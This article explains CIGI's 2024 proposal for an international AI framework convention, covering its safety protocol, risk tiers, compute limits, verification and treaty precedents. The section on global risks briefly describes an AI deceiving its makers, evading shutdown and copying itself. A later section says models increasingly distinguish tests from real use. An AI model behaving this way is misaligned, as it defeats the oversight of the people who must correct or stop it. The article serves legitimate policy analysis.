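# CIGI's 2024 proposal for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

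## What did CIGI propose in 2024, and why as a framework convention?

In June 2024, four researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, an international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). States would first sign a broad agreement on the aims and principles of cooperation on AI. They would then negotiate narrower treaties, called protocols, on particular problems, beginning with catastrophic risks. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) offer no draft treaty text in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* and call their recommendations preliminary.

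CIGI is an independent, non-partisan institute in Waterloo, Ontario, which has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. Its Global AI Risks Initiative works on international governance of large-scale AI risks. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, recommended a $300,000 grant for the Initiative. Duncan Cass-Beggs, the Initiative's executive director and one of the paper's two lead authors, came to AI from government foresight, which prepares public bodies for several possible futures. He worked at Policy Horizons Canada and then, from 2016 to 2022, led the strategic foresight unit at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. The proposal reflects this background, focusing more on whether institutions could cope with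 a range of futures than on which future is likely.

Stephen Clare, the other lead author, and Zaheed Kara were senior research associates at the Initiative, and Dawn Dimowo was its program manager. The opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of CIGI or its board, although the authors credit CIGI's president, Paul Samson, with substantive contributions. Citations date the paper to late June 2024: the newest work in its bibliography is from 20 June, and *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas 2024), a study of how a framework convention on AI might work, cites a copy consulted on 25 June.

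### A treaty in two steps

A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared objectives, principles and procedures, and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. It has no official legal definition, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work, predates the technique. Villalobos and Maas therefore base their definition on how states have used such treaties. Most are multilateral and aim for near-universal membership. They are also "law-making", which means that each party must meet its obligations whatever the other parties do. Their two-step process distinguishes them from the more traditional stand-alone treaty, which covers one part of a problem and has no process for adding to it. Each protocol is a further treaty that states negotiate and join separately, though usually only parties to the parent convention may join. The best-known framework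 convention is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues favour a framework convention mainly for the timing it allows. States can agree early on goals and procedures, address urgent subjects first, and take longer over contentious ones while still acknowledging that these need an answer. They hope for quick, universal agreement on principles and equally quick but more concrete cooperation among "key actors" on the most pressing dangers. A core group might therefore adopt the safety protocol first, but the protocol would eventually have to apply everywhere, since one country outside it could still build a system that endangers the rest.

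There is also a diplomatic reason for choosing a framework convention. Drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, Villalobos and Maas point out that a standing forum limits states' freedom to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue, and so assures every party a place in later talks. (They have some connection to the proposal, as they thank Cass-Beggs and Clare for comments on their study.) A poorer state that cares most about sharing the gains from AI would thus have some reason to sign before that part was negotiated, though at that stage it would gain only a place in the talks. The method is faster because it postpones the hard bargaining, and signing the convention would not by itself restrict any AI system.

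### Three problems for states to solve together

The case for a treaty rests on the claim that no government can manage some effects of AI alone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues group these effects under three challenges, the first of which is to realise the benefits of AI and share them. They expect advanced systems to speed up science and raise productivity, but doubt that markets would spread the gains. Many people would lack access, since 37 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2023, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. Even in rich countries, the best tools might stay with a few leading firms and highly skilled workers. They also suggest that states jointly subsidise the use of AI to produce global public goods such as vaccines and green technologies, because companies and single governments have too little incentive to do so. Distributing the gains is harder, because lower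 prices would pass some of them to consumers but a large share could go to whoever controls the most productive systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore see a need for international tools to tax and redistribute that share.

CIGI's proposal calls for states to agree on redistribution in advance, arguing that people more readily accept and honour such commitments when they make them before the gains arrive. Its example is the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal under which AI companies would promise to donate profits above a very high level, such as one percent of world economic output. This argument better explains why a company might sign than why it would pay once it had the money. CIGI's proposal describes enforcement as a considerable challenge, but feasible.

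The second challenge is risk. AI can do many kinds of damage, from mistaken diagnoses to mass unemployment, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues concentrate on harm that would be both global and extremely severe. They single out two forms. One is weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm. Someone might combine AI with biotechnology to engineer a new pathogen, build cyberweapons that disrupt critical infrastructure around the world, or spread misinformation until it provokes violence. Better tools would make such acts possible for terrorist groups, organised criminals and careless people. AI would also help defenders, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues are not confident that defence will keep pace, and they worry that some defences, such as mass surveillance, would carry global risks of their own.

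Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Developers increasingly build agents, which make plans and pursue goals with limited oversight. An agent might be hard to switch off because financial markets had come to depend on it, or because it could copy itself faster than operators could shut the copies down. In the extreme case, a system with goals its makers did not intend would deceive them, gather resources, evade shutdown and eventually disempower or eliminate humanity. CIGI acknowledges that this may seem unrealistic, but argues that nobody in 2024 could reliably align an AI system's behaviour with human values, and that the uncertainty called for caution. It also mentions slower routes to disaster, such as AI gradually outcompeting people at their jobs, but sets these aside because the other two risks are clearer.

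Both dangers cross borders, so strict regulation in one country only partly protects its citizens if a laboratory abroad can release the pathogen or lose control of the AI system. Each state also has a strong incentive to gain an advantage by ignoring joint commitments, so CIGI's proposal argues that any agreement would need verification and enforcement.

The third challenge concerns who makes decisions about AI. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote that a small, unrepresentative group of people in high-income countries was choosing which AI systems to develop and release, although the consequences could affect everyone. They want representative procedures in place before larger questions become pressing: whether and under what conditions anyone should build AI that vastly surpasses human abilities, when people should hand the oversight of critical systems to AI, and what rights AI systems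 would have if they gained moral standing. Because this argument is about legitimacy, it would hold even if that group chose wisely.

### Why the efforts of mid-2024 looked insufficient

Much diplomacy on AI was already under way. The UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and UN members hoped to finish a Global Digital Compact, with shared principles for AI, in September. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, planned to monitor how well companies followed a voluntary code of conduct. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, had its own framework convention on AI, which was open to countries outside Europe and let each party decide how to apply it to the private sector. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had issued the Bletchley Declaration on the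 risks of the most advanced models. At a second summit, in Seoul, participants had also promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to link national AI safety institutes.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues welcome these efforts but judge them by whether they would be adequate if AI transformed the world quickly, which is a demanding test. They find no adequate way to distribute benefits on the scale that such AI would allow, no consistent safety standards with the monitoring and enforcement to make them universal, and no legitimate process for deciding when to develop AI far more capable than people. They assess the initiatives as a group in a few sentences, not one by one. Their conclusion about enforcement is easy to accept, since the G7 code was voluntary and the summits had produced declarations.

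The case for a new treaty as the remedy is more open to dispute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review researchers who start from the same patchwork but consider a new agreement unworkable in the near future, because states are rivals and negotiation and ratification are slow. These researchers would instead strengthen the existing regime complex, the set of overlapping institutions and agreements with no single treaty above them. The disagreement is largely about speed. CIGI's authors think AI may advance too fast for piecemeal improvement to keep up, while their opponents think treaty-making will be too slow. The proposal's two-step design is an attempt to address that slowness.

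### What the convention would contain

The convention's suggested objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive artificial intelligence on behalf of all humanity", which is broad enough to cover all three challenges. A set of principles would guide later negotiations. Parties would recognise that AI requires international cooperation, and affirm that decisions should be inclusive so that benefits and risks are shared equitably across humanity. Cooperation would have to be proportionate to the scale of the problem.

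Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose the principle that joint action should be strong enough to achieve the convention's aims in full, but should otherwise intrude as little as possible on state sovereignty and other goals. This wording puts effectiveness first, so a state could hardly object to a measure just for being intrusive and would have to argue that it was more intrusive than necessary. The parties would also commit to addressing the whole range of AI challenges while giving priority to the most urgent, and would prepare for worst cases while staying ready to adapt to milder ones.

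The convention would initially need only one body, a Conference of the Parties, which is the regular meeting of member states that reviews a treaty and negotiates additions to it. The paper recommends leaving other institutions to the protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly. Its tiers of risk and five new or adapted institutions are therefore part of the safety protocol. The paper would also add the usual provisions for reviewing implementation, promoting compliance and settling disputes.

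The proposed structure is light even for a framework convention. According to Villalobos and Maas, such conventions normally set objectives, create organs, and impose broad but binding commitments, such as a duty to take measures or develop policies. CIGI's sketch covers the objectives and organs but has no separate list of general duties for states. States' first specific obligations would come with the safety protocol.

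Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine protocols, grouped by the challenge each would help meet. In the last row, artificial general intelligence means AI that performs at human level on most or all cognitive tasks.

| Sub-objective | Possible protocol | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Realise and share global benefits | Access | Give people everywhere fair access to safe AI tools, and to the skills and capacity to use them |
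| | Global public goods | Put AI to work on goods that serve all humanity |
| | Benefit sharing | Distribute the gains from AI-driven productivity fairly across the world |
| Mitigate global risks | Public safety | Reduce the risks of weaponization and loss of control |
| | Concentration of power | Prevent control of AI from gathering in too few hands |
| | Manipulation | Guard against extremely persuasive AI and protect freedom of thought |
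| | Military use | Reduce global risks from the use of AI by armed forces |
| Ensure inclusive decision making | Legitimate and effective decisions | Create a way to decide on future AI developments that affect everyone |
| | Global dialogue and reflection | Foster worldwide discussion of artificial general intelligence and sentient AI before either may emerge |

CIGI presents the list as an illustration. Existing agreements may already partly cover some of the subjects, and others might fit better in a separate treaty. Naming them early is still useful. Scholefield and colleagues report Villalobos and Maas's advice that a convention on AI should list its likely protocols from the start, with timelines for negotiating them, to avoid being too broad. CIGI names possible protocols but gives no timetable for negotiating them.

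### Why safety would come first

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have states negotiate one of the nine proposed protocols early: the Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI, which they shorten to Protocol on AI Safety. They warn that weaponization or loss of control of AI could cause trillions of dollars in damage and millions or even billions of deaths, possibly within a few years or less. They describe the chance of such dangerous systems appearing within a few years as small, but argue for early negotiation as a precaution. If negotiation takes years and the danger might also arrive within years, waiting for firmer evidence could mean waiting too long.

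CIGI's remaining reason is that agreement on safety may be somewhat easier politically than agreement on, say, redistribution, because every society has an interest in avoiding catastrophe. This is the weakest of the reasons, since all states may want the world to be safe while each prefers that the others bear the restrictions. CIGI itself warns that states have an incentive to break joint commitments, and that warning fully applies here because a safety protocol would restrict the most powerful systems. A common interest may lead governments to negotiate, but they may still not comply with what they agree.

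Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that starting early on safety does not rank it above the other aims. Governments can negotiate on several subjects at once, and other AI problems may deserve equally rapid attention. But they also argue that humanity must avoid catastrophe to enjoy the benefits of AI or make lasting decisions about its future, which makes safety a condition for the other aims. A government mainly concerned with access or redistribution might want more than an assurance that safety does not rank higher, since the safety protocol is the only one of the nine for which Cass-Beggs and colleagues worked out principles, obligations and institutions.

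## How would the proposed Protocol on AI Safety work?

States that joined the Protocol on AI Safety would have three duties. First, a state could not let anyone in its "sphere of effective control" develop or use an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. Second, it would have to follow and enforce common standards for areas such as risk management, suppliers of computing power, legal liability and the accreditation of outside safety evaluators. Third, it would have to cooperate fully with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities. Each state would be accountable to the others for what private companies did under its control. Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer these duties as possibilities for negotiators and say the procedures for monitoring and enforcement need more work.

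### Four tiers of risk

The Protocol would require states to restrict each AI system according to its risk tier, with risk defined as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. Systems with negligible risk to global public safety would face no common restrictions, though individual governments could still regulate them and harmonised liability rules might apply. Anyone who developed or used a system with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under global standards. Applicants might need a third-party safety evaluation and cybersecurity strong enough to stop determined attackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

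Tier three covers "tolerable" risk, which confusingly means more danger than "manageable" risk. Only the international joint laboratory could develop and run these systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to remove them from the competition between companies and countries, which tempts competitors to neglect safety. In tier four the risk is unacceptable, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop the system until better safeguards had lowered the risk to a tolerable level. However, the duty on states would allow the international community to authorise an unacceptably risky system, so negotiators would have to decide whether the prohibition has an exception.

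The tiers apply to existing systems as well as planned ones, and ratings would change as knowledge improved, so a system could move up a tier after its release. A company that runs a model on its own servers could then withdraw it. But developers cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The tiers therefore only work for open-weight models if the rating is right before release.

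### One system's path through the five institutions

Suppose a company wants to train a powerful new system for scientific research. A commission of scientists would already have rated this type of system, using tests of what similar models can do and rougher indicators such as the computing power used in training. The commission would report its findings to a council, the protocol's political body, which would set the boundaries between the tiers.

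If the rating came out as manageable, the company would apply for a licence from a national body. Its supplier of computing power would also need a licence. An international agency would accredit the national body and write the standards it applied. In countries without such a body, the agency could license and audit companies itself. The agency would also monitor compliance by firms and governments.

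A higher rating would bar the company from training the system. The joint laboratory could train it instead, but only if the agency recommended doing so, the council authorised it and the potential global benefits justified it. The laboratory would also do safety research on behalf of all countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not discuss whether the company would receive anything for its designs, or why it would hand them over.

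If the company went ahead anyway and its government did nothing to stop it, the agency would recommend a response to member states. Another state could take the dispute to an adjudicator, which would make findings and recommend remedies or penalties to the council. The council would then decide on enforcement. The sketch leaves open whether member states could act before the council did.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

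Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat how much risk the world should tolerate as a political question for governments to debate, and how risky a given system is as a scientific question to answer using the best available science. Governments could look at the risks societies accept in aviation, nuclear energy or medicines, and weigh a system's dangers against benefits such as faster medical progress. Separating the two questions would let governments agree on a limit while still disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, and let scientists revise a rating without reopening the treaty.

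Scientists will often disagree, so the paper suggests that they produce a reasonable range of estimates and that regulators be guided by those that put the risk highest.

An invented example shows how this rule works. The paper sets no numerical limit for AI, but mentions that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council adopted that figure as the highest risk a licensed AI system could pose, and that estimates for a new system ranged from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. The lowest estimate and the middle of the range (a geometric mean of about 1 in 32,000) would both pass. But the highest estimate is ten times the limit, so the system could not get a licence and would go to tier three or four.

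A system that experts understand better might have risk estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 12,000. Its middle estimate, about 1 in 15,000, is twice as high as the other system's, but it would get a licence because the whole range lies below the limit. Wide uncertainty alone can therefore put a system in a higher tier.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues see an advantage in this rule because it would give developers a reason to improve the science of risk evaluation. The rule also puts the burden of proof on developers, which is contested. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own AI treaty, want developers to show that it is safe.

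Someone would have to decide which estimates are reasonable, and the highest of those would determine the tier. A government that wanted to stop a rival's project would need only one alarming estimate in the range, so the political argument would move into the scientific commission. Alarming estimates are easy to find. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continued. Ten percent over five years is about 2 percent a year, some 200 times the nuclear figure. The survey covered whole areas of risk and counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, so its figures do not apply to a single system, but they suggest how far above 1 in 10,000 a "reasonable" estimate might be. Even the highest estimate could be too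 low. *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns that analysts have not yet thought of many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

Agreeing in advance on how to interpret the range of estimates would help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, sketch a threshold for biological misuse that would take effect when the 90th percentile of simulated estimates passed a set limit, so that a single outlier would have less influence.

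Rating systems one at a time also misses the risk that accumulates across them. If a hundred systems each posed an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 100 a year. The protocol is also meant to prevent disasters far worse than damage to a reactor core, which is a reason to set a stricter limit for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk and accounting for accumulated risk across many systems as unsolved problems.

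### Slow progress and fast progress

Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two simplified futures. In one, AI capabilities advance more slowly than expected and researchers find good ways to control AI. Few systems, if any, could then cause a global catastrophe, and national governments could regulate most systems. States would still coordinate on basics such as cybersecurity to keep the most powerful models from malicious actors and rules against openly releasing models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory would have few or no systems reserved for it, and tier four would be empty.

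In the fast scenario, AI capabilities advance rapidly and nobody has a reliable way to control or align AI. Licensing would have to stop everyone inside the system from producing dangerous models, and states would also have to keep outsiders from getting the computing power to do it. Many of the most advanced systems would move to the joint laboratory. Even there, staff would not train the most powerful models they could, in case these escaped human control.

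The same treaty would work in both futures and let states move between them. Advances in safety research could move systems to a lower tier, while cheaper computing power or more efficient algorithms could give many more people access to dangerous capabilities. To have this flexibility, states would have to set up inspections, licensing and a very expensive laboratory before they knew whether they needed them, a drawback the paper does not discuss.

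### Risk tiers and compute limits

Most other proposals for AI treaties set their thresholds by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Among those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in 2025, the threshold where regulation would start ranged from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's proposal to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Compute is an attractive measure because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and because AI chips are physical goods with a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to track than ideas or data.

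Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wrote a full draft treaty to postpone AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more detailed and stricter than CIGI's. The table compares its limits with CIGI's tiers and with a treaty by Tolga Bilge that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

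| Proposal | No special oversight | Licence or approval | Joint laboratory only | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Negligible risk | Manageable risk | Tolerable risk | Unacceptable risk |
| Bilge's treaty | Below 10²³ FLOP | None | 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | Below 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | None | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |

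With a numerical limit, developers know in advance what the law allows, but the limit can be set at the wrong level and goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need only approval and monitoring unless the parties had lowered the limits. This is one reason their draft would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can also get around a training limit by letting a finished model use more computing power when it answers.

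CIGI's tiers avoid these problems in principle, because the commission could raise a system's rating however the system gained its abilities. But the commission also has to rate planned systems, which can't be tested before they are trained, so in practice it would have to rely on numerical indicators such as compute, like the other proposals. The main difference is that CIGI would let scientists choose and update the indicator, while the other proposals write it into the treaty.

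The two designs also differ on the joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to align very advanced AI with human values, so moving the work to a shared facility would not make it safe. They would consider a globally monitored project only as one of the conditions for ending the halt. CIGI's laboratory addresses the race between developers, but would solve the alignment problem only if its safety research succeeded. Much therefore depends on whether the commission can distinguish tolerable systems from unacceptable ones.

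### Can anyone measure the risk?

In 2024 Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote that risk assessment methods were in their infancy, but thought that reliable and reproducible ones might appear within years. Bengio and colleagues, whose lead writers include Stephen Clare, a co-author of CIGI's proposal, found in February 2026 that this had not happened. Tests before release still did not reliably predict how a model would behave in real use. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Computer scientists could not give the robust, quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide, and that the comparison with nuclear power assumes.

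Work by Anterola and colleagues shows how far one could get in estimating the expected harm from AI by July 2026. For misuse, they multiply the expected number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success would do, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. For cyberattacks, they could base part of the calculation on data about existing crime, though many of the other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any number, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. They do not calculate expected harm from loss of control. For AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, they propose watching for a jump in the pace of progress instead.

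Their model also accounts for how a company releases a system, since open weights can expose the world to more harm than access through a controlled service. The same system might belong in tier two if released one way and tier three if released another, so CIGI's tiers would have to be based on both the system and how it is released.

Given the state of the science, ranges for the most capable systems would be wide. If regulators applied the conservative rule strictly, many systems would end up in the joint laboratory or be prohibited because nobody could show that they were safe. Governments might accept that, or they might loosen the limit until their own companies' systems passed.

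### Can anyone check compliance?

Verification is now its own research field, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), but some of its tools are much further along than others. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were among the least mature, including meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and hardware off-switches. One estimate he cites is that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Inspectors can already visit sites, and power consumption can reveal large computing facilities, though it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

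Finding undeclared computers is harder than monitoring known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that states could control monitored sites, if necessary by cutting their power, and could track new chips because so few companies can make them. Satellites can identify an undeclared data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, by its large cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state that tried to hide its chips could also conceal larger ones.

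CIGI's plan would require states to open their facilities to monitoring, but this would do little about facilities that the monitors do not know exist. As algorithms improve, dangerous systems will need fewer chips, so the relevant sites will become harder to find. A protocol could start with inspections of large, known data centres, which would cover the leading developers, but it would provide less assurance about everyone else over time.

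### What the sketch leaves open

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give the council the decisive powers but don't specify how it would vote or how seats would be allocated. If decisions needed unanimity, any member could block a prohibition on its own system. Under majority voting, the United States or China could lose a vote on its most valuable technology and might leave, or never join. Scher and colleagues address this by making those two countries the first members of an executive council that others might join later. This is more likely to keep both countries in, but it is hard to reconcile with CIGI's principle that a globally representative process should decide on risks to everyone.

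The joint laboratory's funding and location are also undecided. The laboratory would need enough computing power to train systems more advanced than any a company could legally build, and those systems would be in the host country's territory. CIGI lists concentration of power as a subject for a separate protocol, but states might not negotiate that protocol until after the laboratory had opened.

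The proposal mentions sanctions and penalties without saying what they would be or what would trigger them. It also says little about countries that stay out. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, yet the fast-progress scenario depends on denying outsiders the computing power to build dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues would do this through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and possibly further action to disrupt a project. The CIGI proposal acknowledges that it has not worked out how to persuade states to join institutions that would constrain them, or how to verify and enforce the constraints.

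## What do earlier framework conventions suggest about the plan?

CIGI proposes a kind of treaty that states have used for decades, but says little about how earlier ones turned out. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the UN climate convention and the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime as examples of framework conventions in one footnote. In another, they list nuclear energy, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change, aviation and financial institutions as partial models for cooperation on AI. They analyse none of these cases, and they don't mention the World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco convention, which Villalobos and Maas use as an example.

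Of the two treaties in the footnote, the climate convention had no protocol in force until almost 13 years after states adopted it, while the organised-crime convention had one after about three. According to CIGI's proposal, dangerous AI systems could appear within a few years. The plan therefore needs a timeline closer to that of the organised-crime convention.

### How long protocols have taken

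A protocol binds no state until enough states have ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound. The table therefore shows the time from when each parent treaty was adopted to when its first protocol came into force. Most of the dates come from United Nations treaty records and from Villalobos and Maas, who also discuss the biodiversity convention.

| Parent treaty | Adopted | In force | First protocol in force | Time from adoption to working protocol |
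|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Vienna Convention) | March 1985 | September 1988 | January 1989 (Montreal) | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate change | May 1992 | March 1994 | February 2005 (Kyoto) | 12 years 9 months |
| Biodiversity | June 1992 | December 1993 | 2003 (Cartagena) | About 11 years |
| Organised crime | November 2000 | September 2003 | December 2003 (human trafficking) | 3 years 1 month |
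| Tobacco | May 2003 | February 2005 | September 2018 (illicit trade) | 15 years 4 months |

If states had adopted CIGI's convention in June 2024, the month the paper was published, a safety protocol would come into force in July 2027 at the pace of the organised crime convention, in March 2028 at the pace of the ozone convention, or in October 2039 at the pace of the tobacco convention. These dates don't include the work before adoption. Poland circulated a draft framework convention on organised crime in September 1996, four years before the General Assembly adopted the final text. Even the faster precedents are therefore slow for a danger that might arrive within a few years.

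Most of the Kyoto Protocol's delay came after the negotiations. Governments adopted it in December 1997, but it needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified. The protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it in November 2004, which started the final 90-day countdown. By then it had well over 55 parties and was about to bind 128, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004), a press release from the UN climate secretariat.

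An AI protocol would need its own conditions for entry into force, and CIGI does not suggest any. If the protocol required ratification by the countries with most of the world's computing power, the United States or China could delay it for years. Without that requirement, it could take effect sooner, but perhaps without authority over the companies that matter most.

The tobacco case shows that a popular parent treaty does not guarantee a quick protocol. The preamble to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2018) describes the parent convention as one of the UN's most rapidly ratified treaties. Yet the parties did not adopt the protocol until November 2012, and it took almost six more years to come into force, which required 40 ratifications. It had 72 parties at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to Eliminate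 Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. China signed in January 2013 but has not ratified, and the United States has not signed.

The tobacco protocol resembles CIGI's in one respect, because both require states to control a supply chain. For tobacco, this includes a system for tracking and tracing products. Such duties are harder for governments to carry out than a statement of principles. But during the long wait for the tobacco protocol, its parent convention already covered measures to reduce demand, such as taxes. CIGI's convention would have no comparable duties in place if its safety protocol were late.

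### Why ozone and organised crime moved quickly

States began work on the Montreal Protocol before they had adopted its parent, the Vienna Convention, and they adopted the protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention came into force. The final act of the 1985 conference, in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), records that a working group had made considerable progress on a protocol about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer, but could not finish it. The conference asked UNEP to continue the talks without waiting for states to ratify the convention, and authorised another conference "if possible in 1987". It urged every state to control its own emissions in the meantime. Two months after the 1985 conference, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which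 made the danger much harder to dismiss.

Only 36 states took part in the Vienna conference, including the United States and the Soviet Union, while China sent observers. In September 2009 the convention and its protocol became the first treaties in UN history to be universally ratified, according to the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions*. This is good support for CIGI's idea that a core group could adopt a safety protocol and extend it to everyone later.

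States also had economic reasons to join. According to ECOLEX's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties a year after the protocol came into force. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. The parties amended the protocol five times between 1990 and 1999, covering more chemicals and tightening the rules. CIGI hopes parties to its proposed convention could make similar adjustments as AI changes.

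A single committee drafted the organised crime convention and its protocols at the same time, and the General Assembly gave the committee a deadline of 2000. According to the United Nations, the first drafts of the protocols came from the United States and Argentina on human trafficking, Austria and Italy on migrant smuggling, and Canada on firearms. Only the firearms protocol missed the deadline, by a few months. Each text needed only 40 ratifications to enter into force, with no condition about which countries they came from.

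The organised-crime convention, one of CIGI's two examples, also has much firmer duties than CIGI's sketch. Its parties must make it a crime to take part in an organised criminal group or launder the proceeds of crime, and must adopt measures for seizing those proceeds. During the negotiations, governments discussed the convention as a treaty that could stand on its own, with optional protocols. The example therefore supports putting more into the parent treaty than CIGI proposes.

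AI shares some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaties. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so parties could refuse to sell them to countries outside the protocol. But refrigerator makers could stay in business by replacing CFCs with other chemicals, while a company that gives up a more powerful AI system has no substitute for the advantage it wanted. Governments can also measure CFCs by weight, but nobody can yet reliably measure the risks that CIGI's tiers depend on. The organised-crime treaty was politically easier because it targeted criminals, whereas an AI protocol would restrict companies that governments may regard as national assets.

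The precedents favour drafting the parent treaty and its protocol together, and negotiators could still do this. CIGI's text is ambiguous about the order. It describes states signing the convention first and then developing protocols, but its proposed next steps include working on both with governments and other interested groups.

### The case for a framework, and the objection about speed

Villalobos and Maas support a framework convention on AI, but they think an ordinary one could easily fail. They intend their chapter to complement the CIGI paper, and Cass-Beggs and Clare commented on it. They finished it after the CIGI paper, citing work they consulted as late as 30 August 2024.

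The main argument for a broad treaty in "Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges" is that it could keep rival groups of countries in one agreement. The paper describes a scenario without such a treaty, in which the United States and its allies agree on model safety but avoid rules that would make them lose their lead. Countries left out might form another agreement, perhaps led by China, with strong duties to share benefits and strict measures against risk. The two sets of rules could conflict, and could also entrench a hierarchy between countries. A framework convention could include safety and benefit sharing from the start, in terms vague enough for both groups to accept, and leave the details to protocols.

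Vague duties are also useful when nobody knows what a technology will do. Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control early on, when its effects are hardest to foresee. A detailed treaty written in haste might fix the wrong rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend. A framework convention allows states to wait for better evidence before writing the detailed rules. Its general duties also usually set a minimum, so ambitious governments can go further at once.

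Other governments may treat the minimum as all they have to do. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes slow cuts in emissions partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. Slow action on AI may do more damage, as some of its harms could come sooner or be harder to repair. They also worry that states will ratify a vague convention and refuse the protocols that would give it force. The public might then believe that international rules exist when the important ones do not, and governments might neglect better solutions.

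The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück has a more basic objection to relying on later protocols. According to Villalobos and Maas, she argues that states' need for a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate. Postponing specific and enforceable duties makes the first agreement easier to reach, but any protocol that contains them is still likely to be slow and difficult to negotiate.

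The ozone talks partly fit her argument. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention before they could agree on CFCs, then reached agreement within two and a half years. A stalemate can therefore be short when evidence improves and the main powers want a settlement. Climate negotiators had the same kind of treaty but waited much longer for a settlement. The legal form seems to matter less than whether the main powers will accept the costs, and a framework convention on AI could not make them willing.

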